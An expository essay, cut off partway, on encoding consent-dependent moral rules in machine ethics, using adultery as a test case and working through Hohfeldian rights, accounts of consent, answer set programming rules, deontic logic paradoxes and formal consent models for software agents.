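# Encoding moral rules that depend on consent in machine ethics, with adultery as the test case

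## The question, and why adultery is a hard case

Machine ethics is the attempt to build systems that judge or choose actions by moral standards. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and its work ranges from essays on what a machine should do to working prototypes. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 49 papers describing 48 such machines. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) identifies the lack of a widely accepted ethical theory as a basic obstacle to building them.

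Some moral rules pose a further difficulty because they depend on what people have agreed to. In an example from *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (Bolinger, 2019), a person who takes a mug with the owner's permission borrows it and wrongs nobody, but the same act without permission violates the owner's rights. Under a consent-dependent rule, an act is wrong only if certain people have not validly consented to it. Valid consent is, roughly, consent that a competent person gives freely and with enough knowledge. Can a machine hold such a rule?

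Adultery is a hard case for machine ethics because people disagree about whether the spouse's consent removes the offence. Extramarital sex is sex between a married person and someone other than the spouse, whether or not it is wrong. Adultery is extramarital sex considered as an offence against a norm. In an extract that Stanford Law School published from her book *Adultery* (2016), the legal scholar Deborah Rhode traces the evils of adultery to deceit and betrayal, and infers that adultery with the open consent of everyone concerned "stands on different footing". Others think that such consent changes nothing. When Rhode wrote, twenty-one US states still had criminal prohibitions on adultery, though they almost never enforced them.

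### Judging, advising and acting

A machine may judge, advise or act. A judging machine receives a description of an act and returns a verdict. An advising machine answers a person who is deciding whether to do something. An acting machine makes its own choices, which may affect people who never dealt with it. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, writes about acting machines. Singh argues that a responsible software agent has to accommodate the wishes of its own users and, through other agents, the wishes of those agents' users, and proposes consent as the basis for doing so. *MoralityGym* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that make sequences of moral decisions.

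No machine can commit adultery, so the acting task arises indirectly, when a machine helps a person commit or conceal it. For example, a scheduling assistant may book the hotel room or tell the spouse that the evening was a work dinner.

The tasks allow different responses when a fact is missing. A judging machine can answer conditionally ("wrong, unless the spouse agreed"), and an advising machine can tell the person to find out. The scheduling assistant must either book the room or not. Some writers would bar machines from acting alone where there is no consensus on the right course. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension, so barring machines from acting does not remove the problem.

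The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of agent: machines that merely have moral effects, machines with safety designed into them (such as an autopilot), machines that use moral premises in their own reasoning, and full moral agents, of which humans are the only known example. A machine that reasons with a rule about adultery is the third kind. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that machine ethics is a consistent notion at all, since weak versions count things as "having an ethics" that nobody ordinarily would, and strong versions may apply to nothing. That doubt matters less here, because a machine can represent a rule correctly or incorrectly whether or not it is a moral agent.

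### Ana, Ben and Carl

Ana and Ben are married. Ana sleeps with Carl. The case has three variants:

- Ben agreed beforehand.
- Ben did not agree.
- Nobody knows whether Ben agreed.

Most writing on consent concerns a simpler arrangement. Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, takes "A consents to B's φ-ing" as the standard relation, where A and B are separate individuals and φ is an action. For example, a patient consents to a surgeon's cutting, which would otherwise be an assault. Ana and Carl fit this pattern in both directions, since each consents to what the other does. A machine that checks whether the participants have consented will find no consent missing in any variant, because the person whose agreement is in dispute takes no part in the act.

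Theft can also involve an absent person, since the owner may be in another room when someone takes the mug. But the owner is connected to the act through the mug, whereas Ben owns nothing that Ana and Carl use. In *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025) propose that an agent R needs consent from an agent G if R intends an action that requires or affects a resource under G's sovereignty. Sovereignty covers a person's body, goods and knowledge, and for simplicity each resource has exactly one holder. The paper does not discuss marriage, but under its condition Ana needs Carl's consent and Carl needs Ana's, because each has sovereignty over their own body. Neither needs Ben's consent, so all three variants get the same verdict. To make Ben's consent necessary, a modeller would have to list Ana's fidelity among his resources, which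 is close to saying that he owns part of her.

A more natural source for Ben's standing is a promise Ana made, when she married him or at some other time, not to sleep with other people.

### Claims, duties and waivers

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) developed a vocabulary for stating exactly how owning differs from being promised. *Rights* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005, revised 2025) defines his terms as follows. A has a claim that B do φ if and only if B has a duty to A to do φ. A has a privilege to do φ if and only if A has no duty not to do φ. A has a power if and only if A can alter her own or another person's claims, duties and other such positions. B has an immunity against A if and only if A lacks the power to alter B's claims, duties and other such positions.

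In the example, Ben has a claim against Ana that she not sleep with others, and Ana has the matching duty to Ben. A waiver is the claim-holder's release of the other person from that duty. If Ben waives his claim, Ana gains a privilege. Philosophers call his ability to do this a normative power, which is an ability to change what others may or must do by an act meant to change it. The promise that created the duty was also an exercise of a normative power.

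These terms also explain why Ana and Carl's consent cannot settle the matter. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, notes that, without authorisation, I cannot waive a duty you owe to a third person; for example, I cannot meaningfully consent to your taking somebody else's car. Carl can release Ana from duties she owes him, but he has no power over what she owes Ben, so Ben has an immunity against him.

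Ownership and promise differ in who bears the duty. An owner's claim holds against everybody, so any stranger who takes the mug breaches it. A promise binds only the person who made it. If Ben's claim rests on Ana's promise alone, only Ana needs a waiver, and Carl does not breach the claim because he promised Ben nothing. If Carl does wrong, it must be for another reason, such as helping Ana break her word.

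Consent cannot remove every moral duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the right that a promise be kept as an example of a waivable right, and the right to life as an example of an inalienable one, which its holder cannot give up. If the duty not to commit adultery is only a promise between spouses, then adultery is like borrowing and surgery, and Ben's agreement is enough to remove the breach. People who hold that adultery is wrong whatever the spouses agree have to deny that the duty is only a promise.

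A valid waiver removes only the duty owed to the person who gives it. In Renzo's example of lending a car, the owner's consent removes the borrower's duty to the owner, but the borrowing may still be wrong overall if it badly inconveniences the owner's family. Conversely, Bolinger points out that saving a life can justify taking the mug without consent. A consent-dependent rule about adultery should therefore cover only one ground of wrongness, the breach of what Ana owes Ben, and not harm to their children, which Ben's waiver doesn't affect. Hurtig goes much further and argues that consent never changes the moral status of an act, because the reasons for and against the act exist before anyone consents and it is puzzling how consenting could add to them or subtract from them. If he is right, there are no consent-dependent rules to encode, though he acknowledges that nearly everybody thinks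 otherwise.

### What Ben has to do in order to consent

Philosophers give three accounts of what consent is. On the first, consent is a state of mind, for instance a decision that one has no complaint, and telling people about it only gives them evidence of it. On the second, consent is an act of communication, like promising. On the third, hybrid account, consent requires both the state of mind and its communication.

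The accounts agree when Ben means what he says and Ana hears him. They also agree when he inwardly objects and says so. In between, they diverge:

| What Ben does | State of mind | Communication | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides that he has no complaint, tells nobody | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| Tells Ana to go ahead, inwardly objects | No consent | Consent | No consent |
| Agrees by letter on Monday; Ana sleeps with Carl on Tuesday and reads the letter on Wednesday | Consent | Consent only if sending is enough | Consent only if sending is enough |

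The letter adapts an example of Hurtig's, in which a host posts an invitation on Monday and the guest reads it on Wednesday. Hurtig finds it obvious that the host consented on Monday, and counts this against the communication account. But this is an objection only to the version that requires the other person to have received the message. Some philosophers require only an attempt to communicate, so they can also hold that the host consented on Monday. Hurtig's example of a paralysed patient who agrees to an operation but has no way to signal it is harder for them to explain.

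According to Bolinger, supporters of the state-of-mind account separate permission from blame. If Ben agreed secretly, Ana's act was permissible, but she is blameworthy because she had no good reason to think it was. If Ben said yes and did not mean it, her act was impermissible, but she is blameless. A machine built on this account therefore needs one output for whether the act was permissible and another for whether the person is blameworthy.

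Renzo gives an example close to secret consent in a marriage. A father watches through a security camera as his estranged son is about to take money from his car. He cannot reach his son and does not want him to become a thief, so he inwardly waives his claim to the money. Renzo argues that the son then does not commit the particular wrong of violating consent, though he still acts disrespectfully by taking the money without asking. Renzo calls such consent defective because something is still owed, perhaps an apology or an explanation. Suppose that Ben learns by chance where Ana is going and, for a similar reason, inwardly waives his claim to her fidelity. If Renzo's view extends to Ben's case, Ana has not broken her duty of fidelity, but she owes him an explanation. Renzo concedes that intuitions about the father's case vary, and some people will say that the father merely forgives his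 son.

Bolinger's objection to requiring an inner state for consent is practical. Suppose a surgeon, Beth, wants to be sure that she will not wrong her patient, Arnold. If consent requires something in Arnold's mind, no form he signs can give her that assurance, and she may reasonably refuse to operate. Consent then fails to serve one of its main purposes, letting people deal closely with one another without serious moral risk. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent, without cancelling it, is ordinarily sufficient on two conditions: people in the community generally know that the behaviour conveys consent, and anyone who does not wish to consent can avoid the behaviour without undue burden. By this standard, Ben has consented if he says "go ahead" and keeps his objection to himself, but probably not if he shrugs.

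Those who think consent must be communicated have an argument about adultery that they lack in other cases. The philosopher Tom Dougherty reasons that releasing someone from a promise requires communication, and that consent should work the same way. Renzo replies that this assumes consent is like releasing someone from a promise, which is what Dougherty needs to prove. But if Ana's duty to Ben comes from a promise, Ben's consent is a release from that promise, so the argument doesn't need the comparison. Anyone who accepts Dougherty's premise about promises should then expect that Ben must tell Ana he consents. The argument still depends on that premise and on the assumption that the duty of fidelity comes from a promise.

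The choice of an account of consent determines what a machine has to look for. Like Bolinger's third parties, the machine is outside the exchange, and a message leaves traces that an unspoken decision does not.

### What an encoding must represent

Whichever account a builder adopts, a record of Ben's consent needs at least these parts:

- The consent giver: Ben, because the claim is his.
- The consent receiver: Ana, because the duty is hers.
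- The act: sex, as distinct from a dinner or a love affair.
- The scope: with whom, on what occasions and for what purpose. Agreement about Carl is not agreement about Carl's brother.
- The time: when Ben agreed, and from when until when the agreement holds.
- Withdrawal: whether Ben has taken his agreement back, and whether he did so before the act.

Published formats cover parts of this list. Haklidir's *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) represents consent to a robot as a tuple ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩: the consenting human, the permitted types of action, the places, the time window, the exclusions, and a flag for whether the robot may pass the permission on, which is off by default. For Ben's agreement, the exclusions could hold "nobody from work" and the time window "while I am abroad", but the tuple has no separate slot for the receiver. The consent instance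 ⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩ from Apeiron and colleagues does include the receiver, along with the giver, the norms the two have agreed, the receiver's stated goal and the action. Any change of agent, action, goal or norms makes a new consent. Neither format has a place for Carl, who would have to go into the description of the act.

Time causes more trouble than the other entries. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that existing software typically treats consent as a one-shot event, and that a withdrawal partway through a delegated task may not reach every part of the system. The two formats also treat old agreements differently. Haklidir treats consent as time-bound, with a risk score that rises as the gap between agreement and action grows. For Apeiron and colleagues, consent stands until someone revokes it or a stated expiry condition is met. If Ben said yes three years ago, named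 no end date and has not mentioned it since, a machine built on Haklidir's principle would have reason to ask him again, while one built on theirs would not. Less contentiously, Renzo argues that nobody can give or revoke consent to past conduct, since otherwise people could never know whether they were acting permissibly. If Ben first agrees a week after the event, he may be forgiving Ana, but the record for that night should still read "no consent".

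There are several positions on whether a machine can handle all this. A builder might write a rule against adultery and make the spouse's consent an exception. The builder might instead treat consent as an act that changes what Ana owes Ben, and have the machine track the change. The machine could also derive its verdict from general principles about promises, deceit and harm, without a rule about adultery, or learn it from many human judgements. Some people would reject all of these approaches because they think adultery is wrong whatever the spouses agree, which would make a consent condition a mistake. Another objection is that nobody can define valid consent in advance in terms a machine could check. Some people would say that other people's consent matters as well as Ben's, since Carl may have a wife. A sceptic may also accept the rule and its exceptions but doubt that a machine could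 ever find out what Ben said.

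## Writing consent into the rule as an exception

The simplest way to give a machine a consent-dependent rule about adultery is to write a rule against extramarital sex that applies unless the spouse has agreed. People who accept the exception usually state it this way too, and Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, notes the common view that ethical rules are defaults, which hold in general but allow exceptions. Programmers have had software for such rules for decades. A person can also trace by hand how the software reached a verdict, which matters because *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) requires an ethical system to be able to state the causes of its decisions.

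### The rule and the three variants

In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and if-then rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Prolog is the classic language of this kind. Answer set programming (ASP) is a later form in which a solver finds the sets of conclusions, called answer sets, that the rules support. None of the published programs discussed here concerns adultery, so the code about Ana, Ben and Carl only illustrates the same techniques.

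```
prohibited(X,Y) :- sex(X,Y), married(X,S), S != Y,
                   not consented(S,X,Y).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters stand for any person. X is prohibited from having sex with Y if X is married to S, S is not Y, and S has not consented to X having sex with Y. "Prohibited" here covers only what X owes S. The program represents consent as a stored fact rather than as an event that changes what X owes.

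The program starts with two facts, `married(ana,ben)` and `sex(ana,carl)`. If Ben agreed, the builder adds `consented(ben,ana,carl)`, so the last condition fails and the program does not derive a prohibition. If Ben did not agree, or if nobody knows whether he did, the builder adds no such fact, so the last condition holds and the verdict is "prohibited".

The verdict in the unknown case comes from negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when the program cannot prove it. *Answer Set Programming A Primer* (2009) illustrates this with a man called Dilbert and a rule that a man is single if he is not a husband. The program cannot prove that Dilbert is a husband, so it concludes that he is single, even though he may have a wife nobody recorded.

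Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, argued that traditional logic programming could not deal directly with incomplete information, and they added a second, explicit negation. The expression `-consented(ben,ana,carl)` holds only if the program can establish that Ben did not consent. As Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, explain, if nothing is known about p, then "not p" is true and "-p" is false. Replacing `not` with `-` in the rule therefore changes one verdict:

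| Variant | Consent fact on file | Rule with `not` | Rule with `-` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben agreed | `consented` | No prohibition | No prohibition |
| Ben did not agree | `-consented` | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Nobody knows | None | Prohibited | No prohibition |

The version with `-` has a trap. Its output is the same when Ben agreed and when nobody knows, so anyone who reads the lack of a prohibition as permission will clear Ana on no evidence. The builder can prevent this with a separate rule for ignorance, using the combination that Gupta and colleagues give for "unknown":

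```
ask(S) :- sex(X,Y), married(X,S), S != Y,
          not consented(S,X,Y), not -consented(S,X,Y).
```

The program then tells the user to ask Ben. Whether that is better than a provisional "prohibited" depends on the machine's task and how bad a wrong guess would be.

Negation as failure works smoothly only if the rules are not circular. The *Primer* calls a program stratified if its predicates fall into layers that let the computer settle a statement before evaluating its negation. Every stratified program has exactly one canonical set of conclusions. The adultery rule is stratified, since the computer can settle consent first and prohibition second. But if Ben tells Ana, "Do what you like, as long as it isn't wrong," the rules become circular. The act is wrong if Ben has not consented, and Ben has consented if the act is not wrong. Two sets of conclusions fit these rules, one with consent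 and one with a prohibition, and nothing in the program favours either. Prolog would loop forever, so the builder has to get a clearer answer from Ben.

### Why an ordinary conditional is not enough

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds to ordinary logic an operator O, "it is obligatory that". Permission to do p, written Pp, means that there is no obligation not to do p: Pp = ¬O¬p. Let m stand for "Ana is married to Ben", c for "Ben consents" and s for "Ana sleeps with Carl". A first attempt at the rule and its exception might be:

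- m → O¬s
- c → Ps

If Ana is married and Ben consents, both conditionals apply. They yield O¬s and ¬O¬s, which contradict each other, and in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Standard deontic logic has no way to let the second conditional override the first.

The builder could write (m ∧ ¬c) → O¬s instead. This is consistent, but the machine must now prove that Ben did not consent before it can conclude anything, and the builder has to rewrite the conditional for every further exception. *Is Computer Ethics Computable?* (Lanzarone and Gobbo, 2008) explains that the underlying problem is that classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In this case, the machine should drop a conclusion when it learns that Ben agreed.

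A defeasible rule holds by default and gives way when a stated exception applies. With defeasible rules, the builder can keep both statements and rank them:

- r1: if m, then normally O¬s
- r2: if c, then normally Ps
- r2 outranks r1

If only r1 applies, the act is forbidden. If both apply, r2 prevails and no contradiction arises.

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, implement priorities in ASP by means of penalties. A weak constraint is a condition that an answer set may violate at a price. Each one has a weight and a level, and the solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level first. Their template for an obligation with an exception, adapted to Ana, needs two penalties:

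- Level 2: a penalty of 1 if Ben has not consented and the answer set does not forbid the act.
- Level 1: a penalty of 1 for forbidding the act at all, so that the solver adds no needless prohibitions.

Without Ben's consent, forbidding the act carries a penalty of 1 at level 1, and not forbidding it carries a penalty of 1 at level 2. The solver forbids it. With his consent, not forbidding the act carries no penalty, so the solver no longer forbids it.

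The same device ranks whole duties. In one test case from Hatschka and colleagues, an agent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child has an emergency and she cannot both help the child and keep the promise. They put the duty to help the child at level 3 and the duty to meet the friend at level 2, and the only answer set contains the duty to help the child. For longer lists of duties, the builder states which duties outrank which. Duties that outrank no others get level 2, those directly above them get level 3, and so on.

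Hatschka and colleagues also tried their method on a learning agent that played Pac-Man, using the solver to filter out moves that broke added norms. In one version, Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange ghost unless he has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating either. He ate an average of 0.002 blue and 0.043 orange ghosts per game. The average running time was 6.7 seconds, the same as for a simpler ban on eating any ghost, so the exceptions and priorities added little running time at this scale. However, the program can tell when the exception applies because it detects Pac-Man eating the first ghost, whereas a machine cannot observe Ben's consent in the same way.

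### Consent under threat

Suppose Ben said yes because Ana threatened to take the children away if he refused. Most people would say that such consent does not count. The builder can replace the last condition of the original rule with `not released(S,X,Y)` and add a second rule:

```
released(S,X,Y) :- consented(S,X,Y), not threatened(S,X).
```

S releases X if S consented and the program cannot prove that X threatened S. The verdict changes as the machine learns more:

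| Facts on file | Is Ana released? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is married to Ben and slept with Carl | No | Prohibited |
| Also: Ben said yes | Yes | No prohibition |
| Also: Ana threatened Ben | No | Prohibited |

Each new fact reverses the verdict without any change to the rules. Without facts to the contrary, the program assumes that Ben did not agree and that Ana made no threats. The second assumption favours Ana. A stricter rule could use `-threatened(S,X)`, so that consent counts only with proof that there was no threat, but few couples could supply that proof.

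Lanzarone and Gobbo wrote a Prolog program of the same shape. An agent behaves wrongly if the agent's action has a bad effect and the case is not exceptional. A case is exceptional if the agent was reacting to something with an acceptable motive, unless the reaction was disproportionate. They ran it on five agents:

- Agent 1 injures someone in response to a gentle invitation: wrong.
- Agent 2 injures someone in response to a physical attack: not wrong.
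- Agent 3 injures someone in response to a verbal offence: wrong.
- Agent 4 lies in response to a valid accusation: wrong.
- Agent 5 lies in response to a false accusation against a friend, to save the friend's life: not wrong.

Lanzarone and Gobbo present agent 3 as the exception to the exception, since violent self-defence is out of proportion to an insult. In the printed program, though, agent 3 fails at an earlier step. No fact lists an acceptable motive for reacting to a verbal offence, so the program never checks the condition about proportion. The verdict is correct, but the example does not test the condition it was meant to illustrate. A test of the rule about threats should therefore remove only the threat and check that the verdict changes, as it does between the last two rows of the table.

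Ganascia used ASP to encode three positions on whether you may lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Immanuel Kant held that you must tell the truth even then. Benjamin Constant replied that you owe the truth only to people who deserve it. In the third position, which is Aristotelian, the agent chooses the least unjust act.

The Aristotelian program rates both lying and murder as bad. Half of its answer sets contain the lie and half contain the truth, until the programmer adds a rule that a lie is better than a murder. The Kantian program accepts only maxims that everyone could adopt while still being able to trust someone, and it requires the truth. In Constant's program, the speaker tells the truth unless the hearer does not deserve it, which is the case if the worst consequence of the truth is worse than a lie. All of its answer sets contain the lie.

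Constant's program is the closest of the three to a rule about adultery with an exception for consent. Ganascia had to add a place for the hearer to the predicate for telling, because the exception depends on who is asking. The predicate `consented` has places for Ben, Ana and Carl for a similar reason. But while the program can work out Constant's exception from the consequences of each act and a ranking of them, somebody has to supply the fact of whether Ben said yes, because it doesn't follow from any ranking.

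### If Ana does it anyway

Suppose that Ben has not agreed. Ana ought not to sleep with Carl, but if she does, she ought to tell Ben. Philosophers call the second duty contrary-to-duty, because it arises only when someone violates another duty. Let t stand for "Ana truthfully tells Ben that she slept with Carl". In standard deontic logic, the case looks like this:

1. O¬s (she ought not to sleep with Carl)
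2. s → Ot (if she does, she ought to tell Ben)
3. s (she does)

Lines 2 and 3 give Ot. Since nobody can truthfully confess to something that did not happen, t implies s. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so Ot gives Os, which means that Ana ought to sleep with Carl. This contradicts line 1, because the system does not allow Os and O¬s together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* calls this principle "inheritance" and gives a well-known example of the problem. If Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, it follows that Smith ought to have been robbed.

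A puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963 shows that giving up inheritance is not enough. Here t means only that Ana tells Ben she did it, whether or not she did, so t no longer implies s. A new fourth statement, written O(¬s → ¬t), is that if Ana does not sleep with Carl, she ought not to tell Ben that she did. By an axiom of standard deontic logic, O(p → q) and Op together give Oq. The new statement and line 1 therefore give O¬t, while lines 2 and 3 still give Ot.

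Rewriting line 2 as O(s → t) removes the contradiction but makes the line redundant. O(s → t) already follows from O¬s, since "if s, then t" is trivially true wherever s is false. O(s → ¬t), a duty to keep quiet if she does it, follows for the same reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes both outcomes as typical, with the statements either contradicting one another or losing their independence.

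Conditional obligation replaces the plain operator with O(t/s), "t is obligatory given s". On a common interpretation, one ranks possible situations, and O(t/s) is true if t holds in the best situations in which s holds. For Ana, the ranking is:

1. She does not sleep with Carl.
2. She sleeps with Carl and tells Ben.
3. She sleeps with Carl and hides it.

She ought not to sleep with Carl, because she does not do so in the best situations overall. Given that she does, she ought to tell Ben, because she tells him in the best situations in which she sleeps with Carl. Inheritance now yields only O(s/s), which is harmless because it means only that she has slept with Carl in the best situations in which she has slept with Carl.

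The drawback is that the machine cannot simply infer Ot from O(t/s) and s, or the first contradiction could return. Yet an adviser needs that step, known as factual detachment, to tell Ana what to do now. Input/output logic is built around this step. It treats a norm as a pair made up of a condition and a duty, and produces the duty when the facts meet the condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is far from obvious how to combine this approach with logics of knowledge. A machine that does not know whether Ben agreed would need such a combination to reason explicitly about its own ignorance.

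Gupta and colleagues handle contrary-to-duty cases in ASP by writing each duty as a constraint that excludes any answer set in which someone violates the duty. The constraint lapses if the violation is already given as a fact. In Ana's case, the ban lapses once the file records that she slept with Carl, and in the only acceptable answer set she tells Ben. The advice is right and there is no contradiction, but the answer set doesn't record that she did wrong, and a machine that judges conduct would have to report that.

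The program for Ana keeps that record, because `prohibited(ana,carl)` is an ordinary conclusion that stays in place after the act. The builder can derive the second duty from it:

```
must_tell(X,S) :- prohibited(X,Y), married(X,S).
```

Writing consent into the rule as an exception avoids the paradox with little effort, because the program contains no logic of obligation. For the same reason, the program would not detect a conflict if another rule produced a duty not to tell. The builder would have to add a check for such conflicts.

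The duty to tell applies only after the rule against adultery has been broken, so it should not be written as an exception to that rule. Hatschka and colleagues explain the difference with the case of a cottage that ought to have no fence, but if it has one, the fence ought to be white. "There may be a fence if it is white" is a different rule, because under the original one even a white fence is undesirable. Likewise, "Ana may sleep with Carl if she tells Ben" differs from "Ana ought not to sleep with Carl, but if she does, she ought to tell Ben". If a couple adopts the first rule, Ana keeps their agreement by telling Ben. Under the second, she has already wronged him, and telling him is the least she can do. Once she has slept with Carl, both rules produce the same advice, so a tester who sees only the advice cannot tell which rule the machine has.

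The cottage case also contains a true exception for cottages by the sea, where a fence is allowed and need not be white. Ben's valid consent is the same kind of exception. It removes the ban and therefore the duty to own up. The program handles this correctly because `must_tell` depends on `prohibited`.

### Putting consent into the definition

A rival encoding leaves the rule without exceptions and puts the couple's agreement into the meaning of "adultery":

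```
wrong(X,Y)    :- adultery(X,Y).
adultery(X,Y) :- sex(X,Y), married(X,S), S != Y,
                 breach(X,S,Y).
```

Adultery is now sex in breach of the couple's agreement, and it is always wrong. If Ben agreed, what Ana did was not adultery.

If the builder defines `breach` as not having the spouse's release, the two encodings give the same verdict in every case. They can differ if `breach` requires an actual agreement and Ana and Ben never discussed the subject. Under the exception encoding, Ana may not have sex with Carl until Ben consents. Under the definition encoding, there is no breach without an agreement, so the builder has to decide whether getting married creates one. The definition encoding is more convenient for couples with detailed arrangements, since "never with a colleague" and "tell me beforehand" can each be a term that Ana keeps or breaks.

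The difficulty then lies in classifying the act. Lanzarone and Gobbo discuss what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open-textured terms, whose meaning nobody can fix in advance for all circumstances. They suggest that a machine could use explanation-based learning to interpret such terms from precedents. The machine uses general background rules to explain why a term applies to a precedent, then turns the explanation into a new rule that mentions only things the machine can check.

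The example uses a small theory of killing with four rules: A kills B if A hates B and possesses a weapon; depressed people hate themselves; anyone who buys something possesses it; and guns are weapons. Given that John is depressed and bought a gun, the system produces a general rule for suicide that mentions only depression and buying a gun. An extended version can replace "gun" with "weapon" or even "dangerous object", but only where somebody has stated that the replacement is allowed.

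Suppose Ana and Ben agreed on "never with a colleague", and a precedent classifies sex with a manager as a breach. If the builder permits the wider category, the method would let the system extend the precedent to a client, or to anyone Ana met through work. But Ana and Ben would argue about whether their agreement covers these cases.

The definition can also hide a moral disagreement. Someone who thinks that Ben's agreement changes nothing can accept that adultery is always wrong, and will object only to the line that defines adultery. The exception encoding puts the disputed condition in the prohibition itself, where a person checking the machine's rules will see it. This is a reason to prefer it when the builder expects people to disagree.

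### Whether the list of exceptions ever ends

Other things besides threats can spoil consent. Ana may have lied about who Carl is. Ben may have been drunk, thought she was joking, or agreed to one evening rather than a standing arrangement. There may also be grounds for lifting the ban without Ben's consent, for instance if he deserted Ana ten years ago. No builder could list every such case, so a critic may conclude that no rule of this kind can work.

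Lanzarone and Gobbo give the example of a ban on vehicles in a public park. The ban has exceptions, such as fire trucks, maintenance cars and vehicles for disabled people, and it is hardly feasible to specify them all. If the ban is written as a default, nobody has to, because the machine applies it unless it can prove that the case is exceptional. A classical conditional with the exceptions built in would require the machine to rule out each of them first. When someone thinks of a new exception, the builder adds a line for it.

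Ganascia connects the objection with moral particularism, the view that morality rests on particular cases and cannot be based on general principles. He suggests that defaults with justified exceptions could reconcile the two, by keeping a general ban on lying but recommending a lie where telling the truth would violate other duties. A particularist could still reply that the list of exceptions only records cases that people have already judged.

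Computing time is a lesser worry here. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) finds that most problems posed by the main ethical theories become intractable, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. But a short stratified program about one couple is simple enough to run quickly.

Default rules let a machine reach a verdict from an incomplete list, but the verdict may be wrong. Suppose Ben agreed only because Ana told him, falsely, that Carl was dying. If the builder listed threats but forgot deception, the program finds no prohibition and produces the same trace as it would for honest consent. Omitting a condition that invalidates consent, as here, makes the program clear people who did wrong, whereas omitting an exception to the ban makes it condemn people who did nothing wrong. Replacing the list of invalidating conditions with "validly consented"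 would shorten the program, but someone would still have to define "validly".

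## Treating consent as an act that changes the rules

A rule with an exception for consent relies on a stored fact that Ben agrees. Somebody adds this fact when he agrees and deletes it if he changes his mind. The record then looks as if he had never agreed, so a machine that reads it later cannot tell whether Ana had permission when she acted.

The alternative is to treat consent as an event. When Ben says "go ahead", he changes what Ana owes him from that moment on. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), a paper on consent between people and robots, cites the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's examples: consent turns a trespass into a dinner party and a theft into a gift.

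Consent can also create duties. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes consent both as a gateway, which gives others access to something protected, and as a commitment that can bind the parties to each other. If Ben says "yes, as long as you tell me afterwards" and Ana accepts, she gains a permission and a duty to tell him. The fact `consented(ben,ana,carl)` records only the permission.

Logic gives another reason to treat consent as an act that changes the rules. *The Order of Physical Law* (2025) points out that in standard deontic logic, any change in the rules has to come from outside the system, whereas Hohfeld's powers are part of the system. With powers in the model, a machine can infer that Ben's consent changes what Ana owes him and that Carl's does not.

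If Ben gives one clear answer about one evening and sticks to it, both approaches give the same verdict, and storing consent as a fact is simpler. An event model is worth the extra work when agreement comes with conditions or changes over time.

### Four requirements for consent

Apeiron and colleagues built a formal model on this idea for people and software agents that need one another's resources. They define consent as an action that removes the normative consequences of infringing, for a purpose and under conditions, a norm that protects someone's sovereignty. Their model has to meet four requirements:

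- An observable act is necessary and sufficient for consent. In the model, someone who has privately given up on a suitcase at an airport, but has told nobody, has not consented to anyone's taking it.
- Each consent covers one agent, one action, one goal and one set of norms. A shopping site exceeds its permission if it infers from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant and recommends baby products before she has said that she wants them.
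- The action must be feasible. The owner of a motorcycle fails this requirement if he lets a friend ride it while knowing that it is broken.
- Consent lasts until someone acts to change or revoke it. A parent who lends a child the car and then goes to sleep still consents.

Apeiron and colleagues say that they follow the hybrid account of consent, but their first requirement doesn't fit it. If Ben says yes but inwardly objects, he has not consented under the hybrid account. The model still records an active consent, so in practice it follows the communication account.

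### Authorisations, commitments and states

Most of the detail in the consent instance ⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩ is in N, the norms that the giver G and the receiver R have agreed. They normally include at least one authorisation and one commitment:

- Authorisation ⟨G, R, c, ⟨p, r⟩⟩: while condition c holds, R may perform the action that brings about p and affects G's resource r.
- Commitment ⟨R, G, p, g⟩: if p comes about, R will bring about the stated goal g.

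The condition c has two parts, c = c_det ∧ ¬c_exp. The authorisation starts when c_det becomes true and expires when c_exp becomes true. The parties can add other norms. For example, someone who lends a friend a car to move house might forbid the friend to park it outside the old house, which is in a dangerous neighbourhood. If the giver consents without being asked, the commitment may be unnecessary.

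Once the parties agree, N joins L, the set of norms in force. Newer norms take priority over older ones, so an authorisation overrides a standing ban. The consent then moves through a life cycle of seven states:

| State | How a consent gets there |
|---|---|
| Negotiating | The parties start to discuss terms |
| Deferred | They fail to agree |
| Active | They agree, and the norms take effect |
| Unrealised | The expiry condition comes true before the receiver has acted |
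| Renegotiate | Either party withdraws |
| Honoured | The parties fulfil every agreed norm, and the receiver achieves the stated goal |
| Violated | Someone breaks at least one agreed norm |

Every state except Negotiating and Active is final.

Four algorithms run the model:

1. To find out who must consent, the program looks up the owner of the resource. If the agent owns it, or already has the owner's authorisation, the agent needs nobody's consent. Otherwise the program returns the owner's name.
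2. To ask for consent, the agent states a goal and negotiates with the owner. Success makes the consent active, and failure makes it deferred.
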